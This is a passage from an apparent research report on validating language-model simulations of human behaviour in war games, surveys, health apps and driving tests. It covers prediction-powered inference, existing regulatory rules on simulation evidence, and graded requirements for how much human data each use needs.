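The main practical argument for simulated commanders is that they can play a game far more often than people can. League and Dawson want to run war games as experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis. This is hard with human players, who differ in background, play better on some days than others, and tend to act when real leaders would wait. Lamparth and colleagues, despite their warnings, also see value in trying out more scenarios and more ways of avoiding escalation than people could play. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes existing software in which AI, people or both can carry out each stage of a game.

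Suppose a planning team runs a thousand simulated games, and in 30 of them the adversary ignores the fleet and closes a port. If the planners hadn't thought of that move, they can build it into the game that officers will play. It doesn't matter whether real commanders would close the port 3% of the time, because the simulation has only supplied an idea for people to examine. But if the planners put the 3% into a risk estimate, they are using the model alone in place of human data.

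Large numbers of runs also give false reassurance that outcomes missing from them won't happen. In Payne's games, a planner would have found hundreds of ways for a crisis to get worse and none in which a side made a concession. Yet the Cuban missile crisis ended with the Soviet Union withdrawing its missiles. Planners who prepare only for the outcomes a model produces may have no plan for an opponent who wants a way out of the crisis.

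Matlin and colleagues believe that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. This would make them better at finding out what a capable adversary could do, but not at predicting what a tired, badly informed or stubborn one will do. It could even make those predictions worse, as happened with models that overrated people's rationality.

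Panda and Reddie raise a similar objection. They consider it a "category error" to call games between models war games, because war games are for studying how people think, not for finding the best strategy. Cohen adds that human players forget things, hold grudges and know less than a language model does. The objection is strong against anyone who uses such games to forecast human decisions, but much weaker against a team that uses them to look for gaps in a plan and then tests the plan with people.

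### What armed forces use now

Cohen knows of very few professional war games that have used language models as independent players outside experiments. Reports from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College tried a simple tabletop exercise in which language models sped up the umpiring. In earlier games, rigid rules had taken up too much of the students' attention. Faster umpiring is useful in a classroom, where an instructor can overrule a strange result and discuss it.

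A tournament called Mindgame will pit US Marines and other service members against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that the tool players use to review their games will include a language model. The adversary itself may not be a language model, so the tournament is not necessarily evidence that armed forces trust one to play a commander.

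In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI-powered adversary in a war game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe notes that military interest has focused on AI as a decision aid, with far less attention to whether it can behave like a realistic opponent.

Interest in using AI in war games is growing quickly. In October 2026, the newsletter article *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed the US Naval War College's first conference on AI in war games and the use of AI in games that evaluate officers. At the end of November, a senior US Air Force official said that AI would transform military war games in the coming years (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If a language model umpires a game that evaluates officers, an officer's result could depend partly on rulings that the model would reverse on a second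 run.

In the War College seminars and the Mindgame tournament, people still make the decisions that the game is meant to teach or test, but the simulated side can affect what they learn. Officers who practise mainly against a language model that never concedes may stop offering opponents a way to back down. A course that uses such a model should therefore also have experienced people play the adversary in some games.

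## Correcting model predictions with a small human sample

In all four fields, the size and direction of a model's errors changed with the model, the question and the group of people, so no standard adjustment can remove them. But a designer who can observe a few hundred people can measure the error in the case at hand and subtract it. The best-known form of this correction is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same basic calculation, called the "difference estimator". *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to simulated participants, treating people's answers as the standard and the model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

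### The estimator

In an invented example, a clinic wants to know what share of its patients take a new medicine as prescribed. A language model reads the records of 10,000 patients and predicts that 62% comply. The clinic then picks another 200 patients at random and counts their pills. The model predicts 60% compliance for these 200, but only 48% comply. The model's prediction is 12 points too high for this sample, so the clinic subtracts 12 from 62 and estimates that 50% of patients comply.

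In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here θ̂ is the estimate of the true share θ, and N is the number of cases that have only a prediction (10,000). X̃ⱼ is the model's input for the j-th of these cases, and f(X̃ⱼ) is the resulting prediction. The number of people observed is n (200), Xᵢ is the model's input for the i-th person, and Yᵢ is what that person did (1 for complying, 0 for not). The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average difference between what people did and what the model predicted.

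The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the clinic repeated the whole procedure many times. If both groups of patients come from the same population, the average prediction has the same expected value in each, so it cancels:

E[θ̂] = E[f(X)] + E[Y] − E[f(X)] = E[Y] = θ

This argument holds even if the predictions are poor. If the model predicted 90% for every patient, the correction would be −42 points and the estimate would be 48%, the same as the estimate from the 200 patients alone.

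With the original model, the estimate is 50%, because the model predicted compliance 2 points lower for the 200 patients than for the 10,000. This suggests the clinic happened to draw slightly too many patients who were unlikely to comply. So a model that is badly wrong about how many people comply can still help detect an unlucky sample.

### How much precision the predictions add

The 2 points are useful only if the model has some idea of who complies. Otherwise they are noise, and adding them makes the estimate less precise. Newer versions of the method therefore multiply them by a weight λ:

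θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Ȳ is the average behaviour of the people observed, and f̄_N and f̄ₙ are the average predictions for the large and small groups. In the example, the estimate is 48 + 2λ. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, because the expected difference between the two average predictions is zero.

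If N is very large, f̄_N hardly varies by chance, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of behaviour and predictions, and r is the correlation between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, λ = rσ_Y/σ_f. With that weight the variance is

σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n

An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so n people plus the predictions are as precise as n/(1 − r²) people alone. The clinic's 200 patients count as about 220 if r is 0.3, 267 if it is 0.5 and 556 if it is 0.8. At 0.5, the margin of error shrinks from 6.9 points to 6.0. With 10,000 predictions, the 200 patients already count as 265 at that value of r, so the clinic would gain little by generating more.

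The benefit of adding model predictions depends only on how well they correlate with people's actual responses. A model that is 30 points too high for everyone is as useful as an accurate one if its predictions separate people who are more likely to comply from those who are less likely equally well. Many substitutes do this poorly. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.197 for digital twins, at which a sample of 200 people plus model predictions is only as informative as a sample of 208 people alone.

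The clinic also has to estimate the best weight from its few human cases, and a bad estimate can add more error than the predictions remove. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that the method improves on the human sample alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20. Using the same people to choose the weight and compute the estimate also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. To correct this, the clinic can split the sample, choose the weight in one half and apply it in the other, then swap the halves and average the results. With 20 cases, this raises the necessary correlation to 0.35.

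### Gains in real studies

The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the combined data gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given alone. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used four inexpensive models from 2024 to estimate Americans' average calorie intake and their average answers to two opinion questions. The uncorrected estimates were off by 35 to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced the average error to 3 to 5%. The best weight on the predictions averaged only 0.05 to 0.3 across the three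 questions, so most of the improvement came from asking 100 people. The predictions increased the effective sample size by 1 to 7% on average, and by 14% at best. When the researchers fixed the weight at 1, as in the first formula, the predictions reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43%.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on health and one on opinions. It used census records of more than three million people as the cases without answers. Language models from 2025 increased the effective sample size for averages by less than 3%, equivalent to about 100 more interviews in the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys increased it by 12% for health and 7.5% for opinions. Gains were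 usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women of the same age and education.

A language model is more useful when a question has no earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. By the formula, that correlation would increase the effective sample size by about 24%.

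Better models may raise these figures, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people's own inconsistency limits the gain from any model.

In an experiment, researchers correct the predictions for the treatment and control groups separately and then take the difference. The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to divide a budget of $5,000 when a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Under the best plan, researchers buy 970 human responses and spend the remaining $150 on two predictions, one with the treatment and one without, for each of 7,500 other cases. The standard error is then 0.043, compared with 0.060 if the whole budget is spent on 1,000 human responses. But the guide's data are invented, and its predictions correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At a correlation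 of 0.35, the same budget would give the precision of roughly 1,100 human responses. The evidence for health trials also comes from simulation so far. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports lower variance in simulated data modelled on BRIGHTEN, a randomised trial of smartphone apps for depression.

A gain of 10% may not be worth the trouble. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who has enough human data to measure the model's error reliably may already have enough to answer the research question. The method makes most sense when each human observation is expensive and a slightly narrower margin of error could change the decision, as in some health studies.

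### Three assumptions

The guarantee first requires the human cases to be a random sample of the target population. Suppose the clinic's sample includes only patients who agree to a pill count, and those who refuse comply much less often than the model predicts. The measured error of 12 points then understates the model's error across the whole clinic, and the estimate of 50% is too high. A larger sample of volunteers would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong figure. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't correct for people who decline to take part. Researchers can reweight the sample to resemble the population, but this works only if they know and have recorded what distinguishes the volunteers.

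The cases without human data must also represent the same population. This is easy to overlook with simulated participants, because a language model can generate the participants as well as their answers. If the clinic used 10,000 generated personas instead of its patient records, the two average predictions might differ because the personas are healthier or better educated than the patients. The corrected estimate would include that difference. Personas drawn from a census or a patient register avoid the problem.

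The second assumption is that the clinic fixed the model and prompt without using the 200 patients. If the model were fine-tuned on these patients until it reproduced their behaviour perfectly, the measured error would be zero, and the model's errors about everyone else would remain in the estimate. Trying fifty prompts and keeping the one that best fits the 200 causes a milder form of the same problem. The same version of the model must also make both sets of predictions. Otherwise, the clinic would measure one model's error and subtract it from another's predictions. The model may have been trained on earlier studies of the same subject. That would spoil a test of how well it predicts new behaviour, but the correction is still valid as long as the model hasn't learned the answers of the people in the human sample.

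The clinic must also have enough human cases in every subgroup for which it wants an estimate. Suppose the model is 24 points too high for younger patients and exactly right for older ones, and the groups are equally large. Subtracting the average error of 12 points corrects the overall estimate, but leaves the estimates 12 points too high for younger patients and 12 points too low for older ones. Something similar happened in the calorie data when Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to seven subgroups. The error shrank in six but rose from 4.6 to 7.3% for women, who made up about half the sample. The clinic could correct each subgroup separately, but if a subgroup contains only 20 of its 200 patients, the margin of error from their data alone is about 22 points.

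### What an average cannot repair

The method needs observed behaviour to supply Yᵢ, so it can't be used for a war that has never been fought. A planner could correct simulated decisions using those of expert players, but would then have to assume that the model's error is the same for real leaders. Correcting predictions for unconscious patients using data from people who can answer would require the same kind of assumption. It would also improve only an average, while doctors need to know what one patient wants.

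Even where human data exist, the method corrects a summary figure and leaves the individual predictions unchanged, which matters when another system learns from them. Suppose the smoking app's designer finds that the language model overrates users' effort by an average of 2 points out of 10. Subtracting 2 from every prediction would lower a message about planning from 7 to 5 and one that cites an expert from 6 to 4. The app would still choose planning, whether or not smokers respond better to the expert, because subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change their order. To correct the policy, the designer would need to measure the error in each of the forty combinations of state and option, and 200 observations would provide only five for each. The designer would also need to correct the predictions of users' next states.

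In the closed-loop merging experiment, the average gap left by Gemini 2.5 Pro already matched the human average, so correcting that average would not have reduced the crashes. Correcting each action separately wouldn't be enough either, because the corrected driver soon reaches situations where the error measured in the recordings may not apply.

The designer can still use the method to evaluate a finished system. If some smokers have used the app with its final policy, the designer can use their measured effort to correct the model's prediction of average effort under that policy.

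### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

A designer who wants to improve the individual predictions has to use the human data to change what the model produces. Krsteski and colleagues compared ways of dividing 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. The estimated average was most accurate when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to increase the gain in precision but also made the results less accurate and less predictable. The researchers recommend using all the data for fine-tuning when a designer needs realistic answers to follow-up questions, although those answers then come without any guarantee.

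Splitting a small sample into separate parts for training and correction wastes data, and cross-fitting reduces that waste. The designer divides the people into, say, five groups, trains a model on four and predicts the answers of the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been predicted. Every person then contributes to both training and correction, but no prediction comes from a model trained on that person's answer. Wei and Zhu used cross-fitting with their conventional models and got gains of 6.5 to 10%, slightly smaller than the gains with models trained on earlier waves.

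Putting real answers in the prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning. It had mixed effects in the smoking studies, but *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found large benefits for opinion polls with current models. The paper measured a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 by itself was equivalent to about 30 people. When its prompt included the real results for half of the survey, it was equivalent to 54 people on the other half. Adjusting the model's answers afterwards with the same kind of information worked less well, making them equivalent to 38 people with simple arithmetic and 34 with a trained statistical model.

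Simple subtraction made the model's predictions for subgroups much more accurate. The model alone was as accurate as surveying 27 members of a subgroup. Bang and colleagues took the real result for the whole population and added the difference that the model predicted between the subgroup and everyone else. This was as accurate as surveying 116 members, because the model made much the same error for both groups and the subtraction removed it. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised the figure to 163.

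These methods borrow information from other questions or groups, so they can fail when the model's error on the new question is unusual. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by measuring the error on the question itself. It increases the effective sample size by a percentage, whereas pooling counts the model as a fixed number of extra respondents. On a broad set of older surveys, the best model was worth 23 people, so pooling made 20 real respondents worth 43 and 100 worth 123. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.35 with human answers, prediction-powered inference adds the equivalent of 3 respondents to a sample of 20 and 140 to a sample of 1,000. The two methods add the same amount at a sample size of about 165.

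Pooling therefore looks better for small samples, but only on average across many questions. On a quarter of the questions, the best model's predictions were less accurate than a sample of 23 people, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. A pollster with hundreds of questions may accept that risk, but a clinic with one question can instead put published results from similar patients in the prompt and reserve the data from its own 200 patients for the correction.

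## What to require before use

Measuring a model's error leaves open how much error is acceptable and who should decide. Because manufacturers and armed forces already use simulations as evidence, regulators have faced both questions before. Their rules deal mainly with physical systems, but several are broad enough to cover a simulated person.

### Rules that already exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published two sets of nonbinding recommendations on models used as evidence. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is for makers of medical devices and covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It excludes standalone AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes, so it does not cover a patient simulated by a language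 model.

A simulated patient is more likely to come under FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for drug companies. It applies when an AI model produces information for a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. An example would be a language model that predicts how many patients will skip doses. The draft sets out seven steps:

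1. Define the question.
2. State what the model will contribute to the answer.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this purpose.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the risk depends on how much the model contributes relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. In June 2026, the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 draft version. The draft would not cover the smoking app unless the app's results supported a decision about a drug. Whether the FDA would regulate the app as a medical device depends on its intended use.

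To sell a fully automated vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval under a binding 2022 regulation. The approval authority must carry out or witness physical tests and can't rely on computer simulation alone. Simulations can add to the evidence if the manufacturer compares them with the real world, estimates the uncertainty in their results and allows a safety margin for it. The regulation lists interaction between road users among the parts of a simulation that a manufacturer may validate. A language model that drives the surrounding cars would therefore almost certainly count as part of the simulation, although the rules on credibility don't mention language models.

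These rules would be hard to meet with a model that runs on its developer's servers. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation that produced evidence for approval, and must be able to rerun any model that uses randomness with exactly the same result. But the developer can update or withdraw an online model at any time. Saved replies would allow an exact replay of one test, but they would no longer fit the situation once new software made the car behave differently. A model with downloadable parameters largely avoids the problem. The European Commission amended the same annex in March 2026, so manufacturers should work from the current text.

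In June 2026, the United Nations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and will bind manufacturers who seek approval in countries that apply it. Reports differ on when it takes effect: Autonomous Vehicle International expected this within about a month, while *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027.

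Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. If a manufacturer used a language model to represent that driver, any error in the model would become an error in the standard. The standard should therefore come from recorded human driving.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) has the broadest definition of a model. It includes any logical representation of an entity or process, which seems to cover a simulated commander. The instruction applies to every part of the department and to models that contractors build for it. Before a model supports a decision, someone must check that it works as designed (verification) and represents the world accurately enough for the purpose (validation). An official then accredits it for one specific use. A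 simulated commander accredited for teaching officers would need a new accreditation before it could inform a decision about buying ships. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, so it would presumably have to approve a simulated adversary.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a stricter manual for simulations that replace live data in weapons tests. It forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of most famous crises, so this rule would prevent testers from using those crises to validate it. The manual doesn't cover war games for planning or teaching, but their designers could adopt the same rule.

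Survey researchers have addressed simulated people most directly. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They see the least risk in clearly labelled pretests and exploratory work. When synthetic responses replace human ones, they recommend still including at least some human respondents. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach, where substitutes would save the most money.

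Their proposed rules would require researchers to disclose what the AI did, whether and how anyone checked it, and how many people answered. Researchers would not have to report the number of simulated respondents, because it reveals little about quality. They also could not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". In May 2026 the disclosure rules were awaiting a vote by the association's members, who are bound by its code. A company that sells synthetic polls could ignore the rules unless its staff belong to the association or its customers insist on them.

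Rothschild and colleagues also accept validating a model on some cases and then using it to simulate others. Hullman and colleagues consider this inadequate unless the tested cases represent the new ones. The stricter view is safer when the result will support a decision.

### A graded requirement

None of these documents specifies how much human evidence each use of a language-model substitute needs. The FDA draft's account of risk is a good starting point because the four uses differ in how much a decision relies on the model.

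In the table's last column, "rule" means a binding requirement and "proposal" means a published recommendation. "Inference" marks an item that no rule or proposal requires but that the test results in the four fields support.

| Use | Least human evidence | Who should check | Finding that should stop the use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | None beforehand, but people must take part in the real study or game | The team | The team plans to report simulated answers as results or to drop the human stage | Proposal: label simulated answers. Inference: the rest |
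| Choosing what to test next | A human test of the model's top choices and of a few picked at random from the rest | The team, following a plan written in advance | The random picks do as well as the top choices | Inference |
| Supplementary use | A random sample of the target population, with enough people in every subgroup reported | A statistician who did not choose the prompt | The predictions add no precision, or the sample was not random | Proposal: include people and report how many. Inference: the rest |
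| Sole replacement, low stakes | A test on a random sample of the cases, with a pass mark set in advance | Someone outside the team | The model misses the pass mark or does no better than a simple rule | Inference |
| Sole replacement, high stakes | The same, plus a test with people who can react, in each kind of situation where an error could do serious harm | An independent authority that can refuse approval | A dangerous error in any of these situations, or no human data for one of them | Rule for driving: no approval on simulation alone. Rule for weapons tests: no validation on training data. Inference: the rest |

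A model that has passed validation should have to pass again if the model version, prompt or population changes. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's past performance will continue. The US Department of Defense requires the record of each check to identify the version and the intended use. Without such a rule, a health agency could validate a model in spring for choosing leaflets, then use an updated version in autumn to decide how much vaccine to order, without validating it again.

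Independence matters most in the last row. In weapons tests, one manager is responsible for developing the model and a separate test organisation decides whether to accredit it. A firm that validates its own synthetic respondents lacks this separation. A pollster who tests a competitor's product isn't neutral either, so a buyer with a lot at stake should pay for an independent test.

### When nobody can check

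The last row rules out using a language model as the sole replacement for human data when a situation is dangerous and no human data exist. But planners still have to prepare for wars that nobody has fought, and doctors have to treat patients who can't speak. What they should do depends mainly on whether they can undo a mistake.

Where possible, the best option is to start small and collect real data, which soon makes the language model unnecessary as a substitute. This suits apps, letters to patients and many products. It is impossible for a war, and it comes too late for a patient who is already unconscious, though hospitals can ask people who are still well about their wishes.

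When researchers cannot check a model directly, they can test it on the nearest behaviour they can observe. For a simulated commander, this might be the behaviour of expert players. The weapons-test manual suggests breaking a model into parts and validating each part and the connections between the parts. A planner could check separately whether the simulated commander interprets reports as officers do, and whether it changes its plan after losses as they do.

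Such a test can show that a model is unsuitable, as when simulated pacifists and sociopaths made the same decisions in a crisis. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is suitable, because people may behave differently in the situation nobody has observed. The manual allows extrapolation beyond the live data when physical laws or other well-established knowledge support it, but no such law connects an officer's choices in a seminar to a leader's choices in a nuclear crisis.

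Planners can also present a range of assumptions instead of a single forecast. The manual recommends sensitivity analysis, a similar exercise, when live data are missing. Running several language models isn't enough to find the range, because they may share the same error. For instance, a range based on the three models in Payne's nuclear games would have left out concessions. People need to widen the range, for example by asking historians how often leaders have backed down.

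A wide range is no obstacle if one decision works well across all of it. In an invented example, a planner fears that an adversary will close the main port, which would cost 200 million dollars. Preparing a second port costs 10 million and prevents the loss. Reserving one costs 2 million and reduces the loss to 40 million. Simulated games and historians together put the chance of a closure anywhere between 1% and 30%. The expected cost of each choice is

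cost of preparation + chance of closure × remaining loss

| Expected cost in millions of dollars | 1% chance | 5% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Reserve a second port | 2.4 | 4 | 14 |
| Prepare a second port | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Across the range of probabilities, reserving a port costs at most 4 million more than the cheapest choice, while full preparation can cost 8 million more and doing nothing 50 million more. The planner can therefore reserve the port without knowing which probability is right. But the choice depends on where the range ends. If the true chance were 90%, reserving would cost 38 million and full preparation would still cost 10 million.

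Sometimes no choice works well across the range, and the planner or doctor should decline to use the model. According to the manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. They should decline when the decision is irreversible, the right choice differs between the two ends of the range, and the model is the only evidence favouring one end. The doctor must still decide how to treat the patient, but can decide with the relatives and without presenting a guess as the patient's own wish.

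### The smoking app from shortlist to stopping rule

The smoking app is an easier case, because a poor message does little harm and real users will soon supply data. The designer has five options in each of eight user states, and could proceed as follows:

1. **Make a shortlist.** The designer has a language model predict the effort for all forty combinations, using several wordings of the prompt. In each state, the shortlist keeps every option within one point of the best, since the designer has already decided to tolerate errors of that size. The designer saves the list, so later updates to the language model can't affect the app.
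2. **Start with 200 users.** The app assigns them at random to two equal groups. One group gets messages from the shortlist. The other gets any of the five options with equal probability, including those that the model ranked last. Each user rates their effort on five activities from 0 to 10.
3. **Check halfway.** Once 50 users in each group have finished, the designer drops the shortlist if its group averages at least one point less effort than the other.
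4. **Decide at the end.** The designer keeps the shortlist only if its group is ahead and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
5. **Switch to real records.** Whatever the result, the designer computes the next policy mainly from what users did. The app continues to give a small share of users random options, so that it can detect changes.

A user who deletes the app should score zero for the remaining activities. If the designer left those activities out, a message that drove away everyone who disliked it could look successful.

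The size of the test follows from the pass mark. Suppose that users' average scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference is

2.5 × √(2/n)

This is 0.5 points halfway through and about 0.35 at the end. At the halfway check, the designer would wrongly drop a shortlist that does as well as random choice about 2% of the time, and would correctly drop one that does two points worse than random choice about 98% of the time. At the end, the shortlist needs a lead of about 0.7 points, which a shortlist with a true advantage of one point would reach about 80% of the time.

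The group with random options supplies 500 records, or about 100 per option, which is within the range of 40 to 200 at which real records beat any number of generated ones in the study by Albers and colleagues. But the average combination of state and option has only 12 or 13 records, and combinations with rare states have fewer. For these combinations, the designer can keep the model's prediction as a prior. If the prediction has the weight of two observations, it makes up 2/14, or about 14%, of an estimate that also uses 12 real records.

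The designer should also ask whether the shortlist is worth making. If it still has four or five options in most states, the model predicts little difference between them, and the app may as well give everyone random options, which would also double the number of random records from the same 200 users. The shortlist is most useful when a bad message could make people delete the app.

Gazi and colleagues describe developing such systems as a cycle. The app learns from its users while it runs, and researchers analyse the records and use what they learn to design the next version. The language model is most useful before the first cycle, when no records exist. In later cycles, the designer could use it to suggest new messages and test them in the same way.

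### The cost of waiting

One objection to waiting is that people may die while researchers collect data. Another is that the usual alternative, an expert's guess, is often no better tested. The second objection is largely right, since GPT-4 forecast one large experiment about as well as experts did. Agencies should therefore hold experts to the same standard as models, recording both sets of forecasts before the data arrive and scoring them in the same way.

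The cost of delay is a good reason to act early, but not to act without measuring the result. Suppose a health agency has a vaccination message that a language model prefers to the current leaflet. There is a 60% chance that the message is better and leads 10 more people a week to get vaccinated. Otherwise it leads 10 fewer to do so. A test takes three weeks. Using the message during those weeks gains, on average,

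3 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 6 vaccinations

If the agency measures the effect during this time, it can withdraw a bad message after three weeks. If it doesn't, and a bad message stays in use for 24 weeks, the other 21 weeks bring an expected loss of

21 × 0.4 × 10 = 84 vaccinations

To measure the effect, the agency still gives the old leaflet to some people, chosen at random. It therefore gives up part of the gain of six, but this is small compared with the loss it avoids.

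The result depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a bad message led 20 fewer people a week to get vaccinated, using the message at once would lose an average of 6 vaccinations over the three weeks, so the agency should test it on a small group first. Delaying an automated car could also lead to more deaths if the car is safer than human drivers. But a manufacturer who makes this argument needs evidence that the car is safer, and a simulation that nobody has checked against human driving can't provide it.
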